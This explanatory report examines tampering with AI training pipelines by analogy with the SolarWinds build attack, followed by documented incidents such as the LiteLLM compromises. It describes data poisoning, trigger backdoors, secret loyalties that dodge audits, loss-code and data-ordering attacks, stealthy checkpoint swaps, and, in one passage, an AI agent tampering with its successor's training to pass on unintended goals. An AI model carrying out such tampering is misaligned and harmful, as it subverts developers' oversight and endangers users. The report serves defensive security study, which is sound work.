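# Protecting AI training pipelines and model weights from build-style tampering

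## What happened at SolarWinds, and what is the equivalent of a software build in AI training?

Software companies write source code and then turn it into the binaries they ship, which machines can run, through a process called the build. A server collects the source files and the outside libraries they rely on, a compiler translates them, and a final step marks the result as the company's official product. An intruder who controls the build can change the product without touching the source code that engineers read. Security researchers classify this as a supply chain attack, meaning one that reaches its victims through a supplier they trust.

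AI developers have a production process broadly similar to a software build. Training turns data and code into *weights*, the numbers a model learns, which developers store as files and then either release or run on their own servers. The *training pipeline* is everything that turns data and code into the deployed model. How closely training resembles a build determines whether intruders could tamper with the pipeline as they have tampered with software builds, and whether the defences software companies adopted would catch them. The attack on the American company SolarWinds is a good comparison because investigators recovered the tool the intruders used to tamper with the company's build.

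### The attack on the Orion build

SolarWinds sells Orion, a product that organizations use to monitor and manage their networks. In December 2020 the security firm FireEye disclosed that attackers had got into numerous public and private organizations through Orion updates carrying a backdoor, in this case hidden code that gave outsiders control of the machine it ran on. The backdoor goes by the name SUNBURST. A separate program, SUNSPOT, had put it there, and investigators found that program on a SolarWinds build server. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* (2021), written by a firm that helped SolarWinds investigate, gives the mechanism in detail:

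1. A scheduled task started SUNSPOT whenever the server booted, under a file name resembling that of a Windows component.
2. Once a second, SUNSPOT went through the running processes looking for MsBuild.exe, the Microsoft tool that drives compilation.
3. When it found one, it read the tool's command line out of memory to see whether the job was an Orion build.
4. If so, it computed a hash of one source file, InventoryManager.cs, and compared the result with a stored value. A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes, so a match meant that this was the exact version the attackers had prepared for. SUNSPOT checked its own replacement file the same way.
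5. It made a backup of the original and moved the replacement into its place. The compiler then compiled the replacement as part of an ordinary build.
6. When MsBuild.exe exited, SUNSPOT put the original back and deleted the backup.

The attackers put much of this effort into keeping builds from failing, since a failed build would have sent a developer to look at the server. The hash checks probably served that purpose, as did a pair of instructions around the inserted code that switched off compiler warnings, which would otherwise have shown up in the build logs. The attackers could also make SUNSPOT finish its current job before stopping, so that nobody would find a half-swapped file.

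The attackers were also patient. They first did a dry run in the October 2019 release of Orion. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack* describes harmless, empty classes that tested whether inserted code would survive. The attackers put the real backdoor into versions released between March and June 2020, then removed their code from the build environment. According to SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* (2021), the company learned of the attack only on December 12, 2020. That early account dated the first suspicious activity to September 2019, but five months into the investigation, SolarWinds had evidence that the attackers had been inside for at least nine months before the dry run. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version. SolarWinds estimates, from a sample of network data, that the attackers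 went on to hack fewer than 100 of them.

### What source review and signatures missed

SolarWinds reported after its investigation that the attackers never modified its source code repository. An engineer who reviewed every line in it would have found nothing wrong, because the malicious version of InventoryManager.cs existed only on the build server while the compiler was running. Source review checks the code that goes into a build, but not what the build server does with it.

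The signature on the updates did not help either. A *signature* is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a given key or identity vouched for a given hash. The vendor's system computes the hash of a finished file and signs it; the customer's machine recomputes the hash and checks that the two match. SolarWinds signed the file after compiling it, so it signed the hash of the backdoored version. Microsoft inferred this from the file's valid signature, and the SUNSPOT analysis supports it. The signature correctly showed that the file came from SolarWinds and that nobody had altered it after signing. It also made the backdoor more useful, because a trusted, signed file can run privileged actions while attracting little attention.

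SolarWinds responded by building its software in three separate environments, with different build systems and separate user credentials, and comparing the results, so that an intruder would have to repeat the same attack in each. It was doing this by mid-2021. The permanent version, set out in SolarWinds' *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* (2022), has a standard environment, a validation environment with no internet connection that only a few staff can enter, and a security environment that scans the product before release. The company creates these environments for each task and destroys them afterwards, so a program like SUNSPOT has no permanent machine on which to wait for a build. Each task also produces a signed statement of what it did, which SolarWinds checks before release. Such a statement is called an *attestation*, which is a signed claim about how an artifact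 was produced or what software a machine is running. The record of which inputs, code, machines and steps produced an artifact is its *provenance*.

Comparing two builds can reveal tampering only if untampered builds are identical, and ordinary builds often are not. SolarWinds therefore had to change its compilation processes across all its products to make its builds reproducible. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the specified artifacts bit for bit. A newer compiler may well produce different bytes from the same source, so Reproducible Builds asks publishers, in *What's in a build environment?*, to record the tools and versions they used. According to OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build*, once several independent parties have rebuilt a program and agree on the result, any copy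 that differs is suspect. If SolarWinds had had such a check in 2020, a clean second server would have produced a different file from the infected one.

### A training run, stage by stage

To train a frontier model, developers first collect text, code, images and other material and copy it into their own storage. They then remove duplicates, filter out low-quality records, fix formats, add labels, and often add synthetic examples generated by another model. Each of these operations produces a new version of the dataset.

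Engineers then write the training code, which defines the model's architecture, and choose settings such as the size of each update and the order in which the model sees the data. Frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX usually supply the underlying mathematics, translate it into instructions for the accelerator chips, and spread the work over many machines. The run also depends on the drivers, schedulers and networking software beneath the frameworks.

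The run is a long series of small steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples, and the program measures the error and computes a gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to reduce the error. The program then moves each weight slightly in that direction. The size of the move depends on the *optimizer state*, the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps for each weight and needs in order to continue exactly. Adam, a widely used algorithm, keeps two: an average *m* of recent gradients and an average *v* of their squares. Leaving out small corrections, it replaces each weight *w* with *w* − *η·m*/√*v*, where *η* is the step size.

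Training takes weeks and machines fail along the way, so the program regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a state of the run from which training can resume. The released model needs only the weights, but a checkpoint used to resume training must also hold the optimizer state, because a run that restarts with the right *w* but the wrong *m* and *v* will update the weights differently than the original run would have.

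This long phase, called pretraining, produces a model that is good at predicting text. Post-training turns it into an assistant through further rounds of training on smaller, more selective data, and some of these rounds use human ratings of the model's answers. Engineers then usually convert the model, for example by quantization, which rewrites the weights as lower-precision numbers so that the model runs faster and uses less memory. Finally, the developer either uploads the files to a model hub such as Hugging Face, which holds more than two million models according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), or keeps them private and serves the model from its own machines. If the files stay private, customers never receive them and so cannot check their hashes.

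Google proposed in 2023 that a training process is a build and training data a dependency, the software term for an outside component that a program relies on. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, filled in the rest: training code corresponds to source code, and the trained model to the finished software artifact. In their slides for ICML, a machine learning conference, Meiklejohn and colleagues take a standard diagram of eight attack points on software, labelled A to H, and redraw it for models. (The text of the paper swaps the letters D and E; the slides' lettering is the one used here.) The diagram has a single box for training. Spread over the stages above, the eight points fall roughly like this:

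| Stage of training | Counterpart in software | Attack points |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Dependencies | D: use of a compromised dependency |
| Training code and settings | Source code | A: unauthorized change; B: compromised repository; C: training from modified source |
| Frameworks and cluster software | Compiler and build server | D, for a tampered library; E: compromised training process |
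| Gradient steps and checkpoints | Compilation | E |
| Post-training | A further build, with an existing model as input | D, E |
| Quantization and format conversion | Packaging | E; F: upload of a modified model |
| Release | Package registry and update | F; G: compromised model hub |
| Serving | Installation and use | H: use of a compromised model |

SUNSPOT belongs at E because it ran on the build server, although it worked by feeding the compiler modified source, which is close to C. The training counterpart would be a program on the cluster that substitutes a data file, training code or a checkpoint while the job is running and restores the original afterwards. Nothing in the structure of a training pipeline rules this out, and there is a documented case of an insider interfering with a company's training runs. A signature on the finished weights would not reveal the substitution because,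 as at SolarWinds, the signing would come after the tampering. Meiklejohn and colleagues claim protection for their signing scheme only at F and G.

### Where the match fails

The mapping treats data as a dependency, which understates its role, because a model's behaviour comes mostly from its data, as a program's comes mostly from its source code. The same training code run on different data gives a different model. The Google white paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) calls datasets arguably more important than the source code of the architecture. Points A to C, which the diagram reserves for code, therefore apply to data too, and the defences there are weaker. Tools for dataset version control are less mature than those for code, and cleaning and copying can change a dataset's contents without anyone giving it a new version number. Human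 review after every transformation may be too expensive. The attackers behind SUNSPOT had to allow for an engineer reading the source, but someone who slips a few hundred documents into a training set of many billions has much less reason to worry that anyone will read them.

Training also gives an attacker more time than compiling does. A compiler finishes in minutes or hours, and SUNSPOT had to check for it every second to swap the file before the compiler read it. A training run can last weeks, and it passes through many intermediate states, each the starting point for the next. The effect of a brief change to the data or weights can therefore persist. If an intruder alters the inputs for one afternoon and then restores them, later checkpoints still carry the effect, though further training may weaken it. Checkpoints are also a target that ordinary builds mostly lack. Chaudhuri and colleagues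 recommend signing all of them during long jobs on shared machines, so that an attacker cannot interrupt a run and have it resume from a corrupted file. But their signing library leaves this off by default, because checkpoints can be huge and signing them slows the work.

Training is also less orderly than a modern software build. It often consists of ad hoc steps across several systems, with no central script that records them, and many training libraries let engineers add new data or code to a job that is already running. A complete provenance record would have to cover all of these legitimate routes into the process. The specialized hardware also makes it harder to isolate a training job the way hosted build services isolate builds.

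SolarWinds' remedy of repeating the build and comparing the results is hard to apply to AI training for two reasons. Repeating a software build costs little, but repeating a frontier training run means paying again for the most expensive thing the developer makes. The second result may also differ from the first even if nobody has tampered with either. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists random processes, dependence on datasets and hardware-specific optimizations among the obstacles to reproducible builds for models.

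Nobody can read a trained model's weights the way experts can, with difficulty, read a software binary. Once investigators knew which Orion file to examine, they turned it back into something close to source code. Microsoft could then report a backdoor of almost 4,000 lines, divided into 13 subclasses and 16 methods, and list the commands it accepted. Even so, finding the right file took a long time. A customer had noticed suspicious activity earlier, and SolarWinds had investigated it with that customer and two outside security companies without finding SUNBURST.

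Weights offer no comparable second chance. They are a very long list of numbers, none of which corresponds to an instruction. Testers can run the model and watch what it does, but only on a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. In 2023 Google compared inspecting a model for planted behaviour to reverse-engineering an executable to find malware. A year later Chaudhuri and colleagues, also writing for Google, said that reverse engineering is feasible for ordinary software, whereas models are opaque. The Orion investigation supports the later view. With a tampered model, investigators might know the exact file, and even the week in which the intruder had access, and still be unable to tell what the intruder had put in it.

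## What could someone who tampers with a training pipeline make a model do?

The attackers who backdoored Orion wrote the hidden code themselves, so they knew exactly which commands it would accept. Someone who tampers with a training pipeline usually has less control. They change what the model learns from, or how it learns, and rely on training to produce the behaviour they want. In experiments, this works well for simple behaviour in small and medium-sized models, but it is much less certain to work for complicated behaviour in frontier models.

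### Sabotage and subversion

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on protecting AI systems from secret modification, divides attacks by purpose. *Model sabotage* makes a model less capable or less reliable, while *model subversion* makes it act for the attacker. A rival state might use sabotage to slow a developer down, for example by making its models less intelligent or more expensive to run. Banerjee and Aarne expect developers to notice sabotage fairly easily because they already benchmark their models. This is convincing for a large loss of ability, but a small loss would be harder to spot, since nobody knows in advance exactly how good a new model should be.

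A crude attacker could give a model a systematic bias, such as slanting every political answer towards one government's views. Evaluators can find this by asking enough political questions, because the bias is always present. A more sophisticated attacker could add a *backdoor*, which is harder to find because the hidden behaviour appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a coding model might write insecure software only for users whose files contain a certain phrase, and testers who don't know the phrase are unlikely to find the problem.

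The most extreme possibility is a *secret loyalty*, where a model covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organization, called the principal. In the most serious version, the model needs no trigger and works out for itself when and how to help. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker may be able to use the same method for all of these. Poisoned data that gives today's model a simple bias might give a more capable model a goal that it pursues strategically. They judged that models at the time could not yet scheme on an attacker's behalf, but might soon be able to.

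According to Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its author presents as a rough research note, the real danger begins when AI matches human experts in AI research. A secretly loyal model could then help build its successors and pass its loyalty on to them. The note also describes a simpler variant, in which a password removes a model's safety restrictions so that the model obeys whoever typed the password. This would be less alarming than a secret loyalty but perhaps much harder to defend against.

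Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built something between a backdoor and a full secret loyalty. They fine-tuned (further trained) versions of the open model Qwen-2.5 with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (weights). The models encouraged users to commit extreme acts, such as political violence, if the user already held extreme views and the act would benefit one particular politician. They did this in about 70% of test conversations that met both conditions, and in at most 1% where the politician was someone else. Auditors who could only converse with the models rarely found the loyalty, even when they knew whom it favoured.

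These models had to recognize a kind of situation, not just a password, but they responded in only one way and did not plan. Even this was harder to teach than an ordinary fixed-trigger backdoor. When Lamerton and Roger trained such a backdoor under the same conditions, it worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 examples. The models learned the loyalty much more slowly, which Lamerton and Roger attributed to the complexity of the behaviour.

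### Poisoned data

Much pretraining data comes from the public web, so an attacker can try to poison it without breaking into anything. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control some percentage of the dataset, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pretraining 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on correspondingly more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each one contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

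The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Collecting more clean data therefore does not protect a developer within this range of model sizes.

Gibberish is of little use to most attackers, so Souly and colleagues also tested other behaviours. They took a half-trained checkpoint of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In a fine-tuning experiment, they taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their percentage. However, the German backdoor slowly weakened when the researchers continued training on clean data, so a backdoor planted early in pretraining may fade before training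 ends.

Banerjee and Aarne extend the result to a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters. If the developer's filter caught 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker would have to plant a thousand times as much, or about 250,000 documents, which would still be only 0.00029% of the training data. This estimate assumes that the same small number of documents works on a model nearly 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained. It also applies only to simple backdoors. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that an outsider could use web data to instil a sophisticated loyalty, which may require much more precise changes.

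Post-training data gives an attacker more precision. It is mostly private, so the attacker generally needs inside access, but with that access they can study the developer's filters before writing the poison. Filters seem to work better when the poison's purpose is more obvious. Lamerton and Roger had another language model rate samples of their training conversations for anything concerning. The poisoned conversations openly contained the bad behaviour, and the rating model picked them out even when they were rare, though less precisely. Banerjee and Aarne describe a newer technique, Phantom Transfer, that disguises the poison so well that a language model failed to filter it out even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

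### Altered training code

An attacker who cannot change the training data may still be able to change the code that processes it. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes an attacker who slips a malicious change into a software library and never sees the data, the training run or the finished model. The change is to the code that calculates the loss, the measure of the model's error. During training, the altered code copies some training examples, adds a trigger to the copies, gives them the attacker's label, and includes the model's error on them in the loss. The rest of the program trains the model as usual, so the model learns its intended task and also learns to give the attacker's label to inputs that contain the trigger.

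In one experiment, an image classifier learned to label pictures with a certain nine-pixel pattern as hens, and did so 99% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 65.3%, the same as without the attack. In another, a text classifier learned to rate film reviews as positive if they mentioned a particular director. The attack worked 98% of the time, with almost no change in accuracy on ordinary reviews.

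This attack is the closest published parallel to SUNSPOT, because the poisoned examples exist only while the job is running. A developer who hashed the dataset before and after training would find no difference. The code is readable, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say that careful review could find the backdoor. But at the time, the tests in three popular libraries checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. The attack also uses extra time and memory, but a developer will notice that only if they know how much the run should use.

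These experiments used small classifiers and are now six years old. Since then, Souly and colleagues have found that a modest number of poisoned examples is enough to compromise much larger language models. Because the altered code in effect generates poisoned data, there is some reason to expect code attacks to work on larger models too.

### Reordered data

Training can go wrong even if every example is genuine and the loss code is clean. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, changed only which examples the model saw at which step. Order matters because each step starts from the weights that the previous one left. For one pass over *N* batches with step size *η*, starting from weights *θ*₁, the final weights are approximately

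*θ*₁ − *η* Σⱼ *g*ⱼ + *η*² Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ *H*ⱼ*g*ₖ

Here *g*ⱼ is the gradient of batch *j* at the starting weights, and *H*ⱼ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first sum is the same in any order, but the double sum pairs each batch with the ones before it, so whoever controls the order can influence the double sum. Training normally relies on a random order to keep such effects from building up in one direction.

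On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, reordering whole batches lowered accuracy from about 90% to between 78% and 80%. Regrouping individual images by how much error they caused lowered it to roughly the level of guessing. Interfering with only the tenth pass through the data could still leave accuracy about 3 percentage points lower ninety passes later. On a set of news articles, however, reordering whole batches made almost no difference.

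Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors this way. They chose ordinary images whose combined gradient resembled that of images with the trigger. The best version worked on 91% of test images if the attacker had access to the model, and on 68% without it. A different trigger worked only about a third of the time at best. The method has to repeat some images and leave out others, so a reliable log of which examples the program used at each step would expose it.

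Later work mainly adds evidence that reordering the training data can be used for sabotage. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) reports that choosing which examples came first lowered a model's accuracy, although the data and labels were unchanged and the model went on learning. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) reports a far larger effect on an arithmetic problem. Models that saw the examples in certain fixed orders reached 99.5% accuracy, while one that saw the same examples in random order reached 0.30%, and a deliberately unhelpful order prevented learning altogether. This is a preprint by a single independent researcher, on a problem with an unusually regular structure, so it is weak evidence of how a large language model would respond. But it suggests that a hash of the training set misses something important, the order in which the model sees the examples. Shumailov and colleagues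 recommend that developers also be able to show where the randomness used to choose the batches came from.

### Edited and swapped checkpoints

An intruder with write access to checkpoint storage can bypass all this and change the weights directly. Banerjee and Aarne give

 such edits a low priority because they think the edits are easy to detect. They have in mind *pruning* and adding random noise. Pruning sets weights to zero, and the zeros are visible in the file. Random noise makes the loss jump, which stands out because developers usually record the loss on held-out text at each checkpoint.

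Both of these are blunt forms of sabotage, and the argument does not apply to a small edit designed to plant a backdoor. The recorded loss is an average over held-out text, so if the trigger appears in a fraction *p* of that text and the edit raises the loss there by *Δ*, the average rises by *pΔ*. If only the attacker knows the trigger, *p* is almost certainly zero, and the edit will change the recorded loss only through its side effects on ordinary text.

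Those side effects can be very small. Lamerton and Roger compared their models' next-word predictions on ordinary conversations with those of the original models, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. It stayed below 0.006 nats per token (a token is a word or part of one). If the text came from the original model, the KL divergence would equal the rise in loss, and 0.006 nats would mean giving each actual next token about 0.6% less probability on average. A developer could easily miss that. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned their models, with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions, rather than editing weights by hand. An intruder could do the same to a stolen copy elsewhere and write the result back over the original.

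So the loss curve is a poor way to detect a careful edit. A hash would reveal one in a finished model or a stored checkpoint, provided that the developer recorded the hash before the edit and the intruder cannot replace the record. Hashes don't help during training, because the weights change legitimately at every step and, as Banerjee and Aarne note, there is no stable hash to check them against.

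Banerjee and Aarne worry about a *model swap*, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the real one. The logs would look normal because they would still describe the real run. The attacker could also take as long as needed to make the substitute do well on ordinary benchmarks. The Forethought author adds that a swap made after the developer's safety audit would escape it, because the auditors examined a different model. He or she thinks a swap could be much easier than sophisticated data poisoning and suspects, as an outsider to the frontier companies, that they do not yet reliably prevent it.

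Editing a checkpoint and swapping it for another are more alike than Banerjee and Aarne's ranking implies. Saving a carefully edited checkpoint over the original amounts to swapping in a nearly identical model. Both attacks leave the loss records looking normal and change the file's hash, so it makes little sense to worry about only one of them.

### Compilers and quantization

A developer can also train a clean model and serve a compromised one if someone interferes with the conversion between the two. Because quantization rounds the weights, the quantized model differs slightly from the one the developer trained. An attacker who knew the rounding rule could look for weights that behave well at full precision and badly after rounding. They would not need to touch the quantization software, and the model would pass any safety test the developer ran before the conversion. The remedy is to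 test the version customers will use.

An attacker who controlled the compiler that prepares the model for a particular chip could add instructions that detect a trigger and change the output when it appears. The weights would be unchanged, so they would still pass hash and signature checks. This is very close to what happened to Orion. As in that case, investigators could read the backdoor once they found it, because it would consist of ordinary instructions.

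### Who could carry out these attacks

The attacks differ in how much access they need, and few attackers could choose freely among them.

| Attacker | What they could tamper with | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Outside poisoner | Public training data | Cannot tell whether the poison got past the filters or survived later training |
| Author of a compromised dependency | Loss code, data loading, compilers, quantization tools | May never see the data or the model; others can read the code |
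| Insider | Post-training data, internal code, checkpoints, the deployed model | Limited to their own permissions; risks prosecution |
| State intruder | Any of these, after breaking in or recruiting an insider | Has to get in and stay hidden; risks retaliation |
| AI agent with write access | Whatever its permissions cover | Depends on its abilities and on how closely people watch it |

An outside poisoner has the easiest access but the least control. The experiments suggest that such an attacker could plant a simple backdoor in a moderately sized model, but whether it would survive a frontier developer's filters and post-training is conjecture. A compromised dependency could reach many developers at once, and any of the other attackers might be responsible for it. Whoever compromises it has to write code that works on models they may never see, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed is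 possible for small classifiers.

Insiders can target their tampering much more accurately. Lamerton and Roger's method needed only a few tens of thousands of synthetic conversations and the ability to fine-tune the model, and an employee who works on post-training may well have both. Deploying the altered model is a separate problem that depends on who can approve a release or write to the servers. Banerjee and Aarne are especially concerned about executives, who may be able to override security controls and explain away unusual access. They consider insiders moderately likely to attempt an attack, and governments the most likely because they have the money, the motive and a record of similar operations. They rank ordinary criminals low, since stealing a model or demanding a ransom pays better.

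An AI agent with permission to change training code or data can do much of what a human insider can. Developers already use models to write code, and several want to automate AI research itself. Banerjee and Aarne worry that an agent with goals its developers did not intend might tamper with the training of its successor so that the new model shares those goals. Forethought describes a human attacker using a password planted in advance to make the agent do something similar. Both scenarios are conjecture. Banerjee and Aarne thought that models at the time probably lacked the intelligence and awareness of their surroundings to carry out such an attack, but judgements like this go out of date quickly. Theirs also applies better to secret loyalties than to simple backdoors, since adding a few hundred documents to a dataset does not take much intelligence. For these simpler attacks, an agent's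 permissions probably matter more than its abilities.

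## Which attacks on AI code, training clusters and model files have happened?

Most real attacks have been cruder than the ones researchers have built. In the best-documented cases, attackers put malicious code into software that AI developers install and used it to steal passwords and keys. In one other case, a company accused an insider of interfering with training itself.

### The ByteDance intern

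In October 2024, rumours spread on Chinese social media that an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had seriously damaged the company's large language model. Chen reports in the *South China Morning Post* that ByteDance confirmed it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with its work. The company rejected the larger claims, which, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*, involved losses of millions of dollars and thousands of graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the computation in training.

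ByteDance sued the former intern that November, alleging that he tampered with the code of an internal model training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. TechNode (2024), relaying a Chinese newspaper's account, adds that the project was a research initiative in the commercialization technology team, and that ByteDance denies any effect on official projects or other business. The company asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that a Beijing district court accepted the case.

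ByteDance certainly dismissed the intern, and it has publicly stood by the charge of interference. The dates, motive and method are its claims in a lawsuit, which the court has only agreed to hear. Insurance Journal's *China's ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) reports that ByteDance declined to comment on the suit, so those details come from Chinese media accounts. The figure of thousands of chips remains a rumour. ByteDance has an obvious interest in understating the damage, but nobody has produced good evidence that it was large.

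If the allegations are true, this is the closest known match to a poisoned training job, because the intern already had access and changed the code that trained the model rather than the finished file. But ByteDance describes model sabotage. Disrupted training gives engineers a reason to look for the cause, and ByteDance had identified a culprit within about three months of the first alleged tampering. Someone planting a backdoor would have tried to keep every job running normally, as the SolarWinds attackers took care not to break a build.

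### Two early package attacks

Most AI code is written in Python, and Python programmers install packages from a public index called PyPI. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package named torchtriton to PyPI. PyTorch, the training framework, already had a package of that name on its own index, which its experimental daily builds depended on. The installation tool gave priority to the version on PyPI, so people who installed those builds over about five days got the attacker's package. It copied system details, login keys and files from their home directories. PyTorch's stable releases were unaffected.

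The December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, which publishes a popular library for image-recognition models, came closer to tampering with a build. An attacker proposed a change to the library's code from a branch whose name contained commands, and the project's automated workflow ran them. The official release process then produced packages containing a cryptocurrency miner, although the public source code was clean. Users noticed that the package on PyPI did not match the source.

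### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program send requests to many companies' language models through one interface. It is not a training tool, but AI developers use it heavily. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports more than 95 million downloads a month. A machine that runs LiteLLM often holds keys to several AI services, which makes it a good target for attackers who want to steal those keys.

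The attack began with another program, Trivy, which scans software for known vulnerabilities. Trivy's developer, Aqua Security, had disclosed an earlier breach on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but not all at once. Aqua thinks the attackers could have used an old credential that still worked to steal the new ones. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* attributes the campaign to TeamPCP, a criminal group. On March 19 the group released a malicious version of Trivy.

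LiteLLM's release pipeline automatically ran the Trivy scanner. Its script always installed the newest version, and JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* points out that the script neither fixed a version number nor checked a hash. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the malicious scanner searched the build machine's memory and found LiteLLM's PyPI publishing token, a string the service accepts in place of a password. On March 24 the attackers used the token to upload their own versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

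LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports initial evidence that the attackers bypassed the official release process and uploaded the two malicious versions directly to PyPI. They did not need to change LiteLLM's source code or its official build. Researchers at the security firm Endor Labs confirmed that the malicious code was missing from the public source, so rebuilding either version from that source would have exposed the attack. LiteLLM later compared 20 earlier PyPI versions with their source and found that all of them matched.

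In LiteLLM version 1.82.7, the malicious code ran when a program loaded one specific file. Version 1.82.8 added a startup file, so the code ran whenever Python started, even if nothing used LiteLLM. The code searched for login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, then encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's. ITPro also describes attempts to spread to other machines in a cluster and a persistent backdoor that could fetch more programs.

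A programming error exposed the attack. Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, installed the package and his computer stopped responding. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the malware started a new Python process, which triggered the malware again, and this repeated until the machine ran out of memory. PyPI quarantined the packages about 40 minutes after the first upload, but better-tested malware might have lasted much longer.

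In August the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the attack to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). This means the attackers held data connected to those companies, not that they entered the companies' systems. Customers running LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, were not affected because the image used fixed versions of its dependencies.

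### LiteLLM in October 2026

After March, LiteLLM changed its release process to separate testing from publishing, stopped using long-lived credentials to upload to PyPI, and began signing its Docker images. An authorized engineer had to start each release, and a special account locked to a device in the company's office had to approve it. On October 21, the new pipeline still "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, in LiteLLM's words.

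Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, reconstruct the attack for the company:

1. On May 27, LiteLLM accidentally put a configuration file in a public repository. It contained the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. The company soon removed the file but never revoked the key.
2. On October 10, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token that the agents used to propose code changes. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, the service that stores its code and runs its releases. It gave the attacker full control of every repository and did not trigger further two-factor checks.
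3. The attacker added jobs to internal repositories that collected any secrets within reach, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker tried to make the release system fetch the package from a different repository. Unable to get the change approved, they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and pushed it through.
5. They started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. LiteLLM had relaxed the office-device rule that same week to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could make a release.

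The relaxed rule probably mattered less than it seems to. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway. They think the attacker used two engineers' identities instead because that left fewer suspicious log entries.

This attack resembles the one on SolarWinds more closely than the March attack does. The official pipeline ran and certified a package built from substituted source code. The tagged source for version 1.107.0 on GitHub was clean, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. SUNSPOT restored the original file to hide its change, but the October attacker left a clue in the Docker image's build record, which gave the source as Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm. An automatic check for the exact name could have stopped the release, though an attacker with an owner's privileges might have disabled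 it.

LiteLLM noticed the malicious release about 80 minutes after it appeared. The package was gone from PyPI by 13:23 UTC, after less than two hours, but the Docker images stayed up for almost another hour while the company woke the people who could remove them. Wiz, a Google-owned security company, counted about 49,000 downloads. The malware again ran whenever Python started, and this time it also looked for the login files of AI coding tools such as Codex and Claude.

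Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that within about four and a half hours the thieves were testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models the accounts could reach. Jensen and Wang report that inside LiteLLM's own systems, the intruder mainly looked for keys to AI services. This suggests that the attacker wanted to use other people's models rather than change them. A stolen key could still lead to model tampering if it gave access to a training cluster or checkpoint storage.

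Early reports of the incident may give the wrong cause. LiteLLM first suspected that the attacker had entered through a recently patched vulnerability and had found tokens in its logs. Two days later, it attributed the attack to the unrevoked key instead.

In May 2026, researchers at Aikido Security found a malicious version of mistralai, a PyPI package. Despite its name, the package is only a tool for calling models from the AI developer Mistral. The same campaign also hit more than 170 JavaScript packages. The attack put malicious code on the machines of people who used mistralai, but it is not evidence that anyone accessed or altered Mistral's weights.

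### Malicious model files on Hugging Face

Attackers can also publish a malicious model and wait for people to download it. On November 26, 2026, a security researcher publishing as malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, and by the next day the models had together been downloaded 2,428 times, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

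All five were in GGUF, a file format popular with people who run models on their own computers. A GGUF file holds the weights and other information, such as a chat template. The template is a small script that arranges the user's messages into the text the model reads, so whoever writes it can insert instructions that the user never sees.

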